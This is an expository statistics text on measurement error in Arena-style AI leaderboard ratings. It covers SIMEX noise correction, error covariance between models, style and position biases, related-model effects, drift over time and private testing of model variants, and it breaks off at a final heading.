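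Noise can slightly widen the gaps between ratings. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) and *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) both prove that settled Elo ratings are biased estimates of skill, even though the win probabilities they predict are right on average. The logistic curve flattens as the rating gap grows, so a fluctuating gap must be larger on average than the true skill gap to predict the right win rate. With two players and 58 points of noise, the excess is only about 2 per cent.

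The slope may also differ between groups of games. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of chess positions that computers judge to be equal, found that the relation between rating gap and score on Lichess changes with the players' level and the time control, so it fitted a flexible curve instead of the standard formula. Pav's sample includes five-minute games and all longer ones, so 0.853 is an average over several slopes.

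The lower minimum deviation makes it possible to test the noise explanation. If classical noise caused the low slope, the slope should be closer to 1 in recent standard games, where ratings move in smaller steps, and about 0.91 with 46 points of noise and the same spread of gaps. If the slope has stayed at 0.85, stretching or the choice of opponents is the more likely cause.

### Cost and confidence intervals

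Pav bootstrapped the confidence intervals. Each round required dozens or hundreds of logistic regressions on about three million positions, so he stopped after 100 rounds. The 95 per cent interval was 0.94 to 0.95 for the corrected rating coefficient and 193.1 to 195.7 for the knight. These intervals were not appreciably wider than those without SIMEX.

He decided that such intervals were somewhat misleading and did not report them for his other results. Reasonable changes to the filters moved the estimates far outside them. For example, the knight's value was 147 without the capture filter. The intervals also depend on the assumption that the true slope in the calibration step is 1, which resampling cannot test.

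He calls the method "cumbersome and slow", notes that the noise affected the real estimates much less than it had affected his simulations, and says he would welcome a different approach.

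## Arena ratings with correlated errors

Pav added noise directly to the rating gaps. That is a reasonable shortcut on a chess site, where each player accounts for a tiny part of the data. An arena, however, fits a few hundred ratings together, and a study may use only ten or twenty of them, each in several pairs. Chance variation in one model's votes also changes other models' ratings, so the errors in different ratings are correlated.

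### How errors spread through shared opponents

Suppose an arena has never compared models A and B directly and estimates both ratings from their matches against C. If lucky results against other models make C's rating too high, A's and B's ratings will be too high by the same amount. This shared error cancels in the gap between A and B, but it widens the interval around each of their ratings.

For models i and j with error variances v_i and v_j and error covariance c_ij,

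variance of the error in the gap = v_i + v_j − 2c_ij.

A leaderboard's intervals supply the first two terms. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the covariance comes from a weighted graph with a point for each model and a line between every two models that have been compared directly. The weight of a line is n × p(1 − p), where n is the number of votes between the two models and p is the chance that the first one wins. A line with a thousand near-even votes has a weight of about 250.

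The weights go into a square table. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one model's lines, and each other entry is minus the weight of the line between two models. Adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction, so the researcher has to fix a zero point before she can invert the table to get the covariances. If one model is the anchor, she deletes its row and column and inverts the rest. Multiplying the results by 173.7² converts them from squared log-odds to squared rating points.

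Now let A and B each meet C in 1,000 near-even votes. The error in the A–C gap has a variance of 1/250 in log-odds, or 121 squared points, giving a standard error of 11.0 points. The B–C gap is equally uncertain, and its error is independent because it comes from different votes. The A–B gap is the difference between the two, so its error has a variance of 241 squared points and a standard error of 15.5 points.

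That figure is the same whatever the zero point. The errors of the separate ratings are not, as three possible choices show:

| Zero point | Standard error of A's and of B's rating | Covariance of their errors | Standard error of the gap if the errors are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A, B and C | 8.2 | −54 | 11.6 |
| Model C | 11.0 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Model D, linked to C by another 1,000 near-even votes | 15.5 | +121 | 22.0 |

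Centring the ratings on their average forces the three errors to add up to zero, so A's error tends to be negative when B's is positive. Anchoring the ratings to D makes A's and B's errors tend to have the same sign, because luck in the votes between C and D shifts both ratings in the same direction. The usual formula for independent errors gives the right answer only when C is the anchor.

Using the wrong error variance makes the correction too small or too large. Suppose the true gaps in a study have a standard deviation of 30 points and every measured gap has the same error variance as the gap between A and B. The uncorrected slope is then 79 per cent of the true slope. Correcting with a standard error of 11.6 points raises it to only 89 per cent, while correcting with 22.0 points raises it to 137 per cent.

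On a large, balanced leaderboard, the covariance hardly matters. If m models all meet each other equally often and the ratings are centred on their average, treating the errors as independent understates the variance of a gap by a fraction 1/m, which is a third with three models and a third of one per cent with 300. The covariance matters more when the leaderboard is small or the schedule is uneven. For example, a group of new models may have met mostly one another, with only 1,000 near-even votes connecting the group to the older models. Every gap between a new and an old model then includes the same error of about 11 points, which averaging over more of these gaps doesn't reduce.

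### What Arena publishes about its errors

Arena calculated its intervals by bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem. It reported that the two methods gave very similar intervals. At the same time, it began using an improved reweighting scheme that gives less weight to battles that appear more often. Reweighting makes the scores more variable, so the new intervals are wider.

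Weights also complicate the covariance. In the general formula for such estimates, the inverse of the graph's table appears on both sides of a second table, which measures how much the weighted votes vary. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. This claim depends on the Bradley–Terry model being right, and it covers bias from sampling but not from voters' taste for a certain style.

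The published intervals are close to what the number of votes alone would predict. If a model's opponents had exactly known ratings, n near-even votes would give its score a standard error of 347/√n points on the chess scale. For the top three models in the earlier snapshot, this formula predicts intervals of ±10.4, ±4.7 and ±6.0, and Arena publishes ±10, ±5 and ±6. With natural logarithms the intervals would be 2.3 times as wide, so the current scores are almost certainly on the base-10 scale. The match also suggests that most of the published error comes from each model's own votes and that the intervals make little or no allowance for people who vote many times. This check is rough, because ties make the intervals narrower and reweighting makes them wider.

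LMArena has released its ranking code, but the sample output lists only a rating, an interval and a variance for each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1124 with a variance of 10.9, and a preview version of it is rated 1098 with a variance of 65.7. Adding the variances gives a standard error of 8.7 for the 26-point gap, which is correct only if the errors in the two ratings are uncorrelated.

Arena's rank spreads ignore covariance too, because Arena builds them by checking whether separate intervals overlap. In the example with A, B and C, a gap of 30.5 points is enough to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The two intervals separate only when the gap reaches 32 points if the ratings are centred, 43 if C is the anchor and 61 if D is. Changing the anchor could therefore turn a clear lead into a tie.

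*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) avoids this by testing the difference between each pair of models directly and counting how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. In simulations where some models were exactly tied, its intervals covered the true ranks 98 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for intervals from bootstrapped ranks.

To get the covariances, the researcher needs the votes. She can resample them a few hundred times, refit all the ratings each time and calculate how the ratings vary together. If the data identify voters, she should resample whole voters instead of single votes. But Arena releases only some of its votes, so an outsider can't reproduce the current board's covariances exactly.

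### Drawing correlated noise in SIMEX

Only the simulation step of SIMEX has to change. Let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the models' rating errors. For each multiplier ζ, the researcher draws one error per model, jointly, from a normal distribution with covariance ζΣ, then adds the errors to the ratings and recalculates the gaps.

Statistical software can draw correlated errors from Σ in one line of code, but a researcher who has a set of bootstrap refits doesn't need to calculate Σ. She picks a refit at random, subtracts the original ratings from it, multiplies the differences by √ζ and adds them to the original ratings. This keeps the covariances and any skew in the errors of models with few votes.

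In the example, this procedure adds noise with variance 241ζ to the A–B gap, whichever zero point she uses. If she instead draws the errors for A and B separately from their published intervals, the added variance is 134ζ, 241ζ or 483ζ, depending on the zero point.

In each simulation, an analyst using SIMEX should draw one error per model and use it in every vote involving that model, rather than draw separate noise for each pair or vote, even with the right variance. Suppose programmers made 10,000 choices between the answers of ten models. Each model appears in about 2,000 choices, and its rating error is the same in all of them. If the analyst draws fresh noise for every choice, the draws average out and the slope hardly differs between simulations. In a linear regression, the corrected slope may still be about right. But Stefanski and Cook's standard error depends on how much the slopes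 differ between simulations, so it will be much too small.

*Simulation—Selection—Extrapolation* (Nghiem and Potgieter, 2018) describes SIMEX with a full covariance matrix for studies where each person has several noisy measurements, whose errors may be correlated with each other but not with anyone else's. In arena ratings, by contrast, errors are correlated across models. If a study uses both a coding rating and a general rating for each model, the errors in those two ratings are also correlated, because the same vote can count toward both. The researcher can handle this by refitting both leaderboards on each resample and drawing both sets of errors from the same refit.

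There is little established practice to follow here. Nghiem and Potgieter note that statisticians have studied SIMEX thoroughly for models with few predictors. They found that when there are more predictors than observations, the ordinary method gives nonzero coefficients to many variables that have no effect, so they added a step that selects variables before extrapolating. Someone with a dozen AI models and a rating for every Arena category could have the same problem. Nghiem and Potgieter also assumed in their simulations that the covariance matrix was known exactly.

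There is even less guidance for cases where the outcome is noisy too. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, note that most of the literature deals with errors in either the outcome or the covariates, but not both. They describe how one mistake in medical records can cause several errors. If the date of a diagnosis is wrong, the patient's recorded health at diagnosis comes from the wrong time, and the time from diagnosis to any later event is also wrong.

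Published examples of SIMEX with noise drawn from a joint Bradley–Terry fit seem to be scarce, so the researcher should first test the method on artificial data with a known slope. To create these data, she has to simulate the votes themselves on the same schedule as the real ones and then refit the ratings.

### Why more votes cannot replace more models

Ten models form 45 pairs, but only nine of the 45 gaps are independent. If we know the gap between one model and each of the other nine, we can calculate the remaining 36 gaps by subtraction.

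A regression on all 45 gaps between the ten models therefore uses no more information than a regression on the models themselves. If the outcome is also a difference between two models' results and the gap regression has no intercept, the two regressions give the same slope. But the gap regression's standard error is 2.3 times too small, because the software treats the 45 rows as independent observations.

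More votes reduce the noise in the ratings, and with enough votes the attenuation disappears. But models also differ in ways unrelated to their ratings, and more votes don't reduce those differences. One model may save more time than expected from its rating because it answers quickly, and another may save less because its coding tool is clumsy. Halving the part of the standard error that comes from these differences takes about four times as many models.

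A bootstrap for the final slope should therefore resample models, keep all pairs among the models drawn, and rerun all of SIMEX on each new sample. Where several models come from one family, such as successive versions of the same model, resampling families is safer because related models tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Style preferences

Arena's regression has included style variables since August 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced them as "style control". The length variable is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

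Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. Arena reported that, after the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds.

Style control now seems to be the default on Arena's main leaderboards. But in August 2025 Arena returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes on search answers differently.

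The adjustment can remove too much or too little. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, so controlling for length may remove some real quality. Unmeasured features, such as a confident tone, still affect the score. Both teams point out that their analyses are observational. A researcher studying minutes saved can run her regression with both the adjusted and the unadjusted ratings, where Arena offers both. If the two slopes differ by more than the noise correction changes either of them, style is a bigger problem than noise.

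When AI models act as judges, a preference for one position can compress the ratings. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that favour whichever answer comes first. Let D be the difference between the chances of choosing the first and the second of two equally good answers. For closely matched models, leaving position out of the regression multiplies the judge's measured sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D². Showing every pair in both orders makes the average preference fair but doesn't prevent this loss. The formula predicted the loss well for 15 real judges on held-out prompts.

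A judge that picks the first answer 90 per cent of the time has a D of 0.8, and its sensitivity falls to 36 per cent. If such a judge produced all the ratings, the gaps would shrink to 36 per cent of their true size, and a slope per rating point would be 2.8 times too steep. SIMEX would make the slope even steeper, because it corrects for noise and this is an error of scale. A mild preference does little harm, since a judge that picks the first answer 55 per cent of the time loses only 1 per cent of its sensitivity.

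AI judges may also favour models from their own family. Liu and colleagues give a case with two families in which a change in the judges' favouritism exactly offsets a change in the models' scores, so every predicted vote stays the same. In that case, no number of votes could show whether one family is better or is only favoured by its own judges.

### Kinship between models

The Bradley–Terry model, in which the rating gap alone determines the odds, also makes systematic errors about closely related AI models. The economist Gerard Debreu explained why in 1960 with an example about recordings of the same piece of music. Someone choosing between two recordings compares the few details that differ, so the slightly better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. A choice between either recording and a different kind of music depends more on taste.

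Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted pairs of models into four groups: versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted

log-odds of winning = k × rating gap,

with k set to 1 for unrelated pairs and free to differ in the other groups. They call k decisiveness. A value above 1 means that votes are more one-sided than the gap implies.

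| Relation | 2023–2024 votes, ties dropped | The same votes, ties counted as half a win | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. Based on the two models' results against the same other opponents, the expected figure is 60.3 per cent. These win rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 points on the Elo scale. The direct win rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so luck in the direct votes can't explain the difference.

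There is good evidence that the effect exists. It persisted when the team used only English prompts, separated coding from other prompts, let each model's score change from week to week, or dropped the first four weeks after each launch. Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99, so launch timing isn't the cause. The size of the effect is less certain. The version figure fell most when the team kept the ties. The middle column treats ties the way Arena does, so it is the most relevant to Arena's own scores. The 2025 data contain only a thirteenth as many votes.

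The number of models also limits the precision of these results. The figure for versions comes from 17 pairs in 12 families. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 1.20 to 1.76 when Bakshi and colleagues resampled whole families. Resampling pairs or voters gave narrower intervals because it does not account for how the figure might have differed with another set of families.

Similar wording and formatting predicted decisiveness better than similar meaning did. If the effect comes from correlated randomness in how voters perceive two answers, the first column of the table implies correlations of at least 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 for the three kinds of relatives. These correlations describe single votes, so they should not go into Σ, which describes errors in the fitted ratings.

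Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, had already proposed a rating model with covariances between competitors, estimated from the votes alone. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, it hardly improved predictions overall and made them worse for pairs of models whose direct votes were left out of the fitting. Adding a few multipliers for known family relations worked better.

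More votes against other opponents don't solve the problem. In simulations based on the fit, about 260 direct votes between two related models were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. With indirect votes, the estimate stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many there were.

Family relations between models have little effect on their ratings, because about 89 per cent of the votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for these relations changed a model's rating by 2.2 points on average and never by more than 8. A correction based on how similar the answers were changed some ratings in the 2025 data by up to 21 points, mostly for models whose answers were unlike those of the other models.

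The effect does change the meaning of a gap. If the outcome is a choice between two models' answers, a regression on pairs of related models will have a steeper slope than one on unrelated pairs. With a reliability ratio of 0.85 and a k of 1.19, the two biases almost cancel, and the slope is 1.01 times its expected size. Someone who compared this slope with the theoretical value would conclude that the ratings had no noise. For outcomes such as minutes saved, no theory determines whether related pairs should differ from other pairs, so the researcher can give related pairs their own slope or check whether the result changes without them.

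She should not multiply the gaps between new relatives by 1.37. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the correction from the older votes to newer models without refitting it, the improvement in predicted win rates was too small to distinguish from zero. With the scores held fixed, the best single multiplier for relatives was about 1.1.

### Putting lasting errors into the correction

A shared writing style makes rating errors similar across a developer's models. If voters like that style, all of the developer's models score too high, and most of the error cancels in the gap between two of them. Bakshi and colleagues found that related models also do unusually well or badly on the same topics. A leaderboard with many coding prompts can therefore raise or lower the ratings of a whole model family together, as can a change in the prompts over time.

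SIMEX can include correlated errors if the researcher assumes their size. In the frontier illustration, the sampling variance is 25 and the assumed style variance is 15. Suppose that half of the style variance is common to all of a developer's models. In each simulation, the researcher draws one error per developer with variance 7.5 and one error per model with variance 32.5, and multiplies both by √ζ. The added noise then has a variance of 80ζ for gaps between models from different developers and 65ζ for gaps between models from the same developer. This method still assumes that style is unrelated to capability and to the outcome.

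The half and the 15 are both guesses, so she should vary both. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) deals with a similar unknown in basketball data. The NBA reviews the last minutes of close games and lists every foul the referees called, but it lists missed fouls only if the reviewers consider them important. In 223 games the reports list 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones, so the referees called at most 78 per cent of all true fouls. If the reviewers list only 60 per cent of the missed fouls, the share drops to 68 per cent.

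The statistical interval around the 78 per cent runs from 74 to 81. More data from games would narrow it, but we still wouldn't know how many missed fouls the reviewers left out, so Guan and Zhou report the result for several possible values. They also calculate the interval by resampling whole games instead of single plays, to account for similarities between plays in the same game. The arena researcher can likewise resample families of models and report her corrected slope for style variances of, say, 0, 5, 10 and 15.

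## Arena pools that change over time

The corrections so far assume a fixed pool of models, voters and prompts. All three have changed on Arena since 2023, and Arena has also changed how it samples and scores votes. Each of these changes can move the rating gap between two models even if the models themselves stay the same.

### A point has meaning only within its pool

A gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should score 64 per cent, with ties counting half, when Arena's visitors vote on the prompts they write. Other visitors with other prompts might give the same two models a gap of 60, and both figures could be right. A single score means even less, because every site sets its own zero point. If zero is the average of all models, adding strong models lowers the scores of the older ones but doesn't change the gaps between them. Arena removed this effect from its leaderboard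 for AI agents on 18 November 2026 by anchoring the scores to a set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

A later snapshot usually includes the votes behind an earlier one, so comparing the two understates how much the ratings have changed. Suppose model A leads model B by 60 points in the first 10,000 votes between them and by 20 points in the next 10,000. The second snapshot combines both sets of votes and shows a lead of about 40 points, so the lead appears to fall by 20 points instead of 40. The shared votes also correlate the errors in the two snapshots. Adding the two error variances as if the snapshots were independent would make the variance of the change three times too large here.

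One refit over all 20,000 votes also gives 40 points. It applies the same rules and zero point to every model, which makes it better than two snapshots for comparing models with each other. But it gives each model a single score, so it can't show change over time.

Chatbot Arena began with Elo updates, which depend on the order of the votes, so its oldest snapshots need extra care. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 contests between two models and reshuffled their order. When the models were nearly equal, a single order could put the weaker one ahead. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings stable.

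### Models enter and leave

Retiring a model doesn't necessarily distort the ratings, because Bradley–Terry can still compare it with newer models through shared opponents, and Arena keeps votes against retired models in its calculation. Distortion arises when the prompts change after the model is retired.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated a changing arena pool with four models and two kinds of task. The simulation had two phases of 1,000 contests each. Most prompts came from the first task in the first phase and from the second task in the second. The models' relative strength depended on the task. Model B, for instance, beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. In one version all four models stayed to the end, and in the other D left after the first phase. When D left, A and D ranked lower than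 when all four stayed, and B and C ranked higher.

The win rates imply that the effect on a gap could be large. On the first task alone, B leads D by 382 points. With equal numbers of votes on both tasks, B wins 55 per cent of the time and leads by 35 points. If D retires before the second task appears, its head-to-head votes with B still put it hundreds of points behind.

The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but because the team chose the win rates, it doesn't show how much retirement has distorted Arena's actual ranking. The ranking that the team treats as correct is also an average over both phases, so a researcher interested only in the newer prompts would want a different one.

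Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The share was 80 per cent among proprietary models and 88 to 89 per cent among open ones. In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 contests, they restricted which models could meet, and the ratings put four of the seven in the wrong order. A well-connected schedule gave the right order. They warn that Arena's own network of contests could break up in this way, but they don't show that it has.

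### Prompts shift

Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1 per cent to 15.7 per cent by December 2024.

Suppose model A leads model B by 200 points on English prompts and trails by 100 points on prompts in other languages. When 23.9 per cent of prompts are in other languages, A wins 66 per cent of the votes and leads by 118 points overall. If that share rises to 43.5 per cent, A wins 59 per cent and leads by 60 points, so B appears to have closed about half the gap even though neither model has changed.

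Real differences in model rankings between languages can be large. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to groups of votes from a public Arena data set of about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok-4, one of the five, came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Scores were spread far more widely in the rankings by language than in the overall ranking. Grouping votes by task alone or by hour made much less difference.

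Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 72 per cent of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same pair went the other way. That would happen even if all voters had the same taste, because 72 per cent of votes cancel when the better model wins 64 per cent of the time. They also write that a 50-point gap implies a win rate of 0.53, but on the chess scale it implies 0.57. And some of their groups have as few as 50 votes for 52 models, so chance widens the spread of scores. Random groups of votes gave much smaller spreads than language groups did, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation, but the size of the language effect is uncertain.

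### Voters change

Now suppose that the models and prompts stay the same but half the votes become random, perhaps because new visitors click without reading. A true gap of 200 points should give the better model 76 per cent of the votes. It still gets 76 per cent from the careful half but only 50 per cent from the random half, or 63 per cent overall. A Bradley–Terry fit turns 63 per cent into a gap of about 92 points. Random votes shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones:

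| True gap | Fitted gap with 10% random votes | Fitted gap with 50% random votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 25 |
| 200 | 176 | 92 |
| 400 | 327 | 151 |

The standard error does not reveal that random votes have shrunk the estimated gap. With 10,000 votes between the two models, it is 4.1 points when every voter is careful and 3.6 points when half vote at random, because Bradley–Terry estimates a gap more precisely when the win rate is closer to 50 per cent. Comparing random halves of the votes does not reveal the shrinkage either.

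SIMEX can't undo this shrinkage. If a true gap of 200 points saves six minutes, the slope should be 0.03 minutes per point. With a fitted gap of 92 points, the slope is 0.065. If sampling noise in the ratings then lowers the estimate to 0.055, SIMEX corrects for that noise and moves the estimate back up to 0.065, further from the true value of 0.03.

If the share of random votes grows over time, the weaker model appears to catch up in successive snapshots. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. To the extent that the filter works, it widens the rating gaps, so the weaker model would appear to fall further behind between snapshots taken before and after the change.

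Careful voters can also become harsher over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Voters judged both answers bad in 17.1 per cent of votes on average, and for the same pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the team could track by network address for at least a month. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote. Controlling for prompt language, content and difficulty lowered the 1.71-point rise only to 1.63.

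Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed at about 66.5 per cent. It had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models. The 95 per cent interval for the change over 2024 ran from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, so a typical gap could still have changed by about 15 rating points.

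Even if voters' preferences between two models stay the same, harsher voting can shrink the rating gap when "both are bad" counts as half a win for each model, as it does in Chen and colleagues' ratings. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5 per cent of decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 71 to 57 per cent of all votes, roughly as happened in 2024. The fitted gap drops from 83 to 66 points. If the rating used only decisive votes, the gap would stay at 119 points.

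### The operator changes the rules

Since March 2026, Arena has collected votes from ordinary chats, which changes both the prompts and the scoring. Arena reports that these chats contain longer and harder prompts, with more coding. They also produce no ties, because Arena discards the vote when a user skips the choice. For example, if the stronger model in a pair wins 66.5 per cent of decisive votes, and 63.5 per cent of non-chat votes are decisive, the rating gap is 74 points when the rest count as half a win. If a third of all votes then come from chats, and the stronger model also wins 66.5 per cent of those, the gap grows to 89 points. Arena also added older chat votes retroactively, so scores for past months could change too.

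Other changes affect particular models or categories. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. In October 2025 it removed prompts that merely resembled code from its coding category and applied the new rule to old votes. Coding scores downloaded before that change therefore measure something different from those downloaded after it.

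Arena records such changes in a public log, which makes them easier to handle than a gradual shift in voters. An analyst can use the log to see which snapshots not to combine, but it rarely shows how much a change affected a gap.

### Private testing and Arena's reply

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the scores before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and argued that choosing the best of many variants inflates scores. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants.)

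Arena replied that the true effect was around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and would vanish as new votes came in. It also pointed out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

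Arena's estimate of the gain from luck is plausible. A score from 3,000 near-even votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would on average score 14 points too high. Picking the best of 20 variants would gain 50 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times the standard error. So most of the simulated gain must come from real differences in how well the variants do on Arena.

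Those differences can still mislead a researcher who wants to measure capability. A developer who picks the variant that Arena's voters like best may be selecting for style, and new votes from people with the same taste won't remove that advantage. Meta's Llama 4 shows how this can happen. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

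Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena. They submitted the same small vision model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is 1.1 standard errors, so Arena is right to call it ordinary noise. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would benefit from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference of 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

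The paper's claim about training data has a similar limit. The team trained a model on three mixtures of data and tested each version on 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with an AI judge. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objected that this test has no human voters and doesn't represent its leaderboard. The result still suggests that developers with more Arena data can tune their models to its prompts, but the experiment didn't measure how many rating points they would gain.

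Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena (2025) announced in May 2025 that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, the winner's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 test votes stay in the calculation, 60 per cent of the lucky excess, or about 7 of the 11 points, would remain after those new votes. Since September 2025 Arena has marked every score from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until the model has enough post-release votes, however many variants the developer tested. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires a developer who wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena now lists retired models publicly and typically gives all public models an equal chance of appearing.

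Arena has still not met two of the main demands in the paper. It sets no fixed limit on how many variants a developer can test, and it shares the results only with that developer. In May 2025 it also said that it would release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July, but under its current policy it promises only a fraction of them.

### When a handful of votes changes the leader

Small changes to the data can also reorder a leaderboard. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the votes with the most influence on a Bradley–Terry ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing five well-chosen votes or reversing three changed the top model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) had found similar fragility in arenas for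 vision, web design and search.

Removing a few votes affects ranks more than regressions. With about 1,800 votes per model, removing one vote moves a gap by a fraction of a point, so five votes can overturn only a lead of a few points. The standard error of each score is about 8 points, so a lead that small was never secure. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be clear after allowing for confidence intervals, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. Thirty random changes hardly affected the ranking. Losing five votes would barely change a slope estimated from gaps of 50 or 100 points.

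Removing a model and all its votes could reorder many of the others. Arena avoids this by keeping the votes of retired models. A researcher who drops old models from her own refit should check whether the gaps between the remaining models change when she puts the old ones back.

### Comparing gaps across dates

The simplest protection is to take all the ratings from one snapshot, so that every gap is measured with the same scoring rules and zero point. This is enough for the study of thirty pairs if all its models were collecting votes in the same months. But she then has to leave out models that were retired earlier, and she can't study change over time.

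To compare two periods, she needs bridging models, which received votes in both periods and did not change in between. She fits each period's votes separately and shifts the scores so that the bridging models have the same average score in both. Product names don't reliably show which models stayed the same. Of the 129 models in Chen and colleagues' data, 23 had names that could refer to a changing model. The team also checked whether the fixed versions had begun to write longer or shorter answers, which would suggest that the developer had changed their settings.

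There is good evidence that references of this kind can remove a drift that all models share. For each of 18 fixed models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting this shared trend reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. But they tested this correction on verdicts about acceptability, not on rating gaps.

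Shifting the average doesn't correct a compressed scale. If half the voters in the second period vote at random, the gaps among the bridging models will shrink too, so comparing the spread of their scores in each period, after subtracting the noise variance, can reveal the compression. Bridging also adds error. With five bridging models and a standard error of 6 points per score, the shift has a standard error of 3.8 points, and every gap between models from different periods contains that same error. More bridging models would reduce it, but few models stay on Arena for long, and those that do are often far below the frontier.

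When the mix of prompts shifts, she can fit ratings separately for each language or task and average the gaps with fixed weights. In the example where A leads by 200 points in English and trails by 100 elsewhere, equal weights give a lead of 50 points in both periods. However, fixed weights can make the estimate less precise. Giving the other languages half the weight raises the standard error by about 17 per cent if they make up 24 per cent of the votes, and more than doubles it if they make up only 5 per cent. She also has to choose the weights, and no statistical test can determine how much Russian prompts ought to count.

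She can also put time into the rating model itself:

log-odds of winning in month t = k_t × rating gap,

where k_t is 1 in a reference month and the ratings of fixed models stay constant. A k_t of 0.8 means that the same gap produced less one-sided votes in that month. This uses all the votes, but it requires each vote's date and enough fixed models that span several months. It also assumes that every gap shrinks by the same proportion. Random voting breaks that assumption, since it leaves 46 per cent of a 200-point gap but only 38 per cent of a 400-point gap. And k_t can't show whether the voters or the prompts changed.

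Once the gaps are on a common scale, she can run SIMEX on them, but she has to rescale their standard errors too. If half the votes are random, restoring a gap from 92 to 200 points also raises its standard error from 3.6 to 7.8. If she entered the published 3.6, she would correct for less than a quarter of the noise variance.

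## A noise correction in a study of AI developers catching up

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, asked whether AI developers improve most in the categories where they trail the leader. Their predictor was a gap between two Arena ratings, and their outcome was the change from one Arena rating to another. One rating appeared in both, so its error did too. They corrected for this, and the slope moved only from 0.487 to 0.480. A slope near 0.5 can hardly move even if the ratings contain a lot of noise, so the small change doesn't show that they contain little.

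### The catch-up slope

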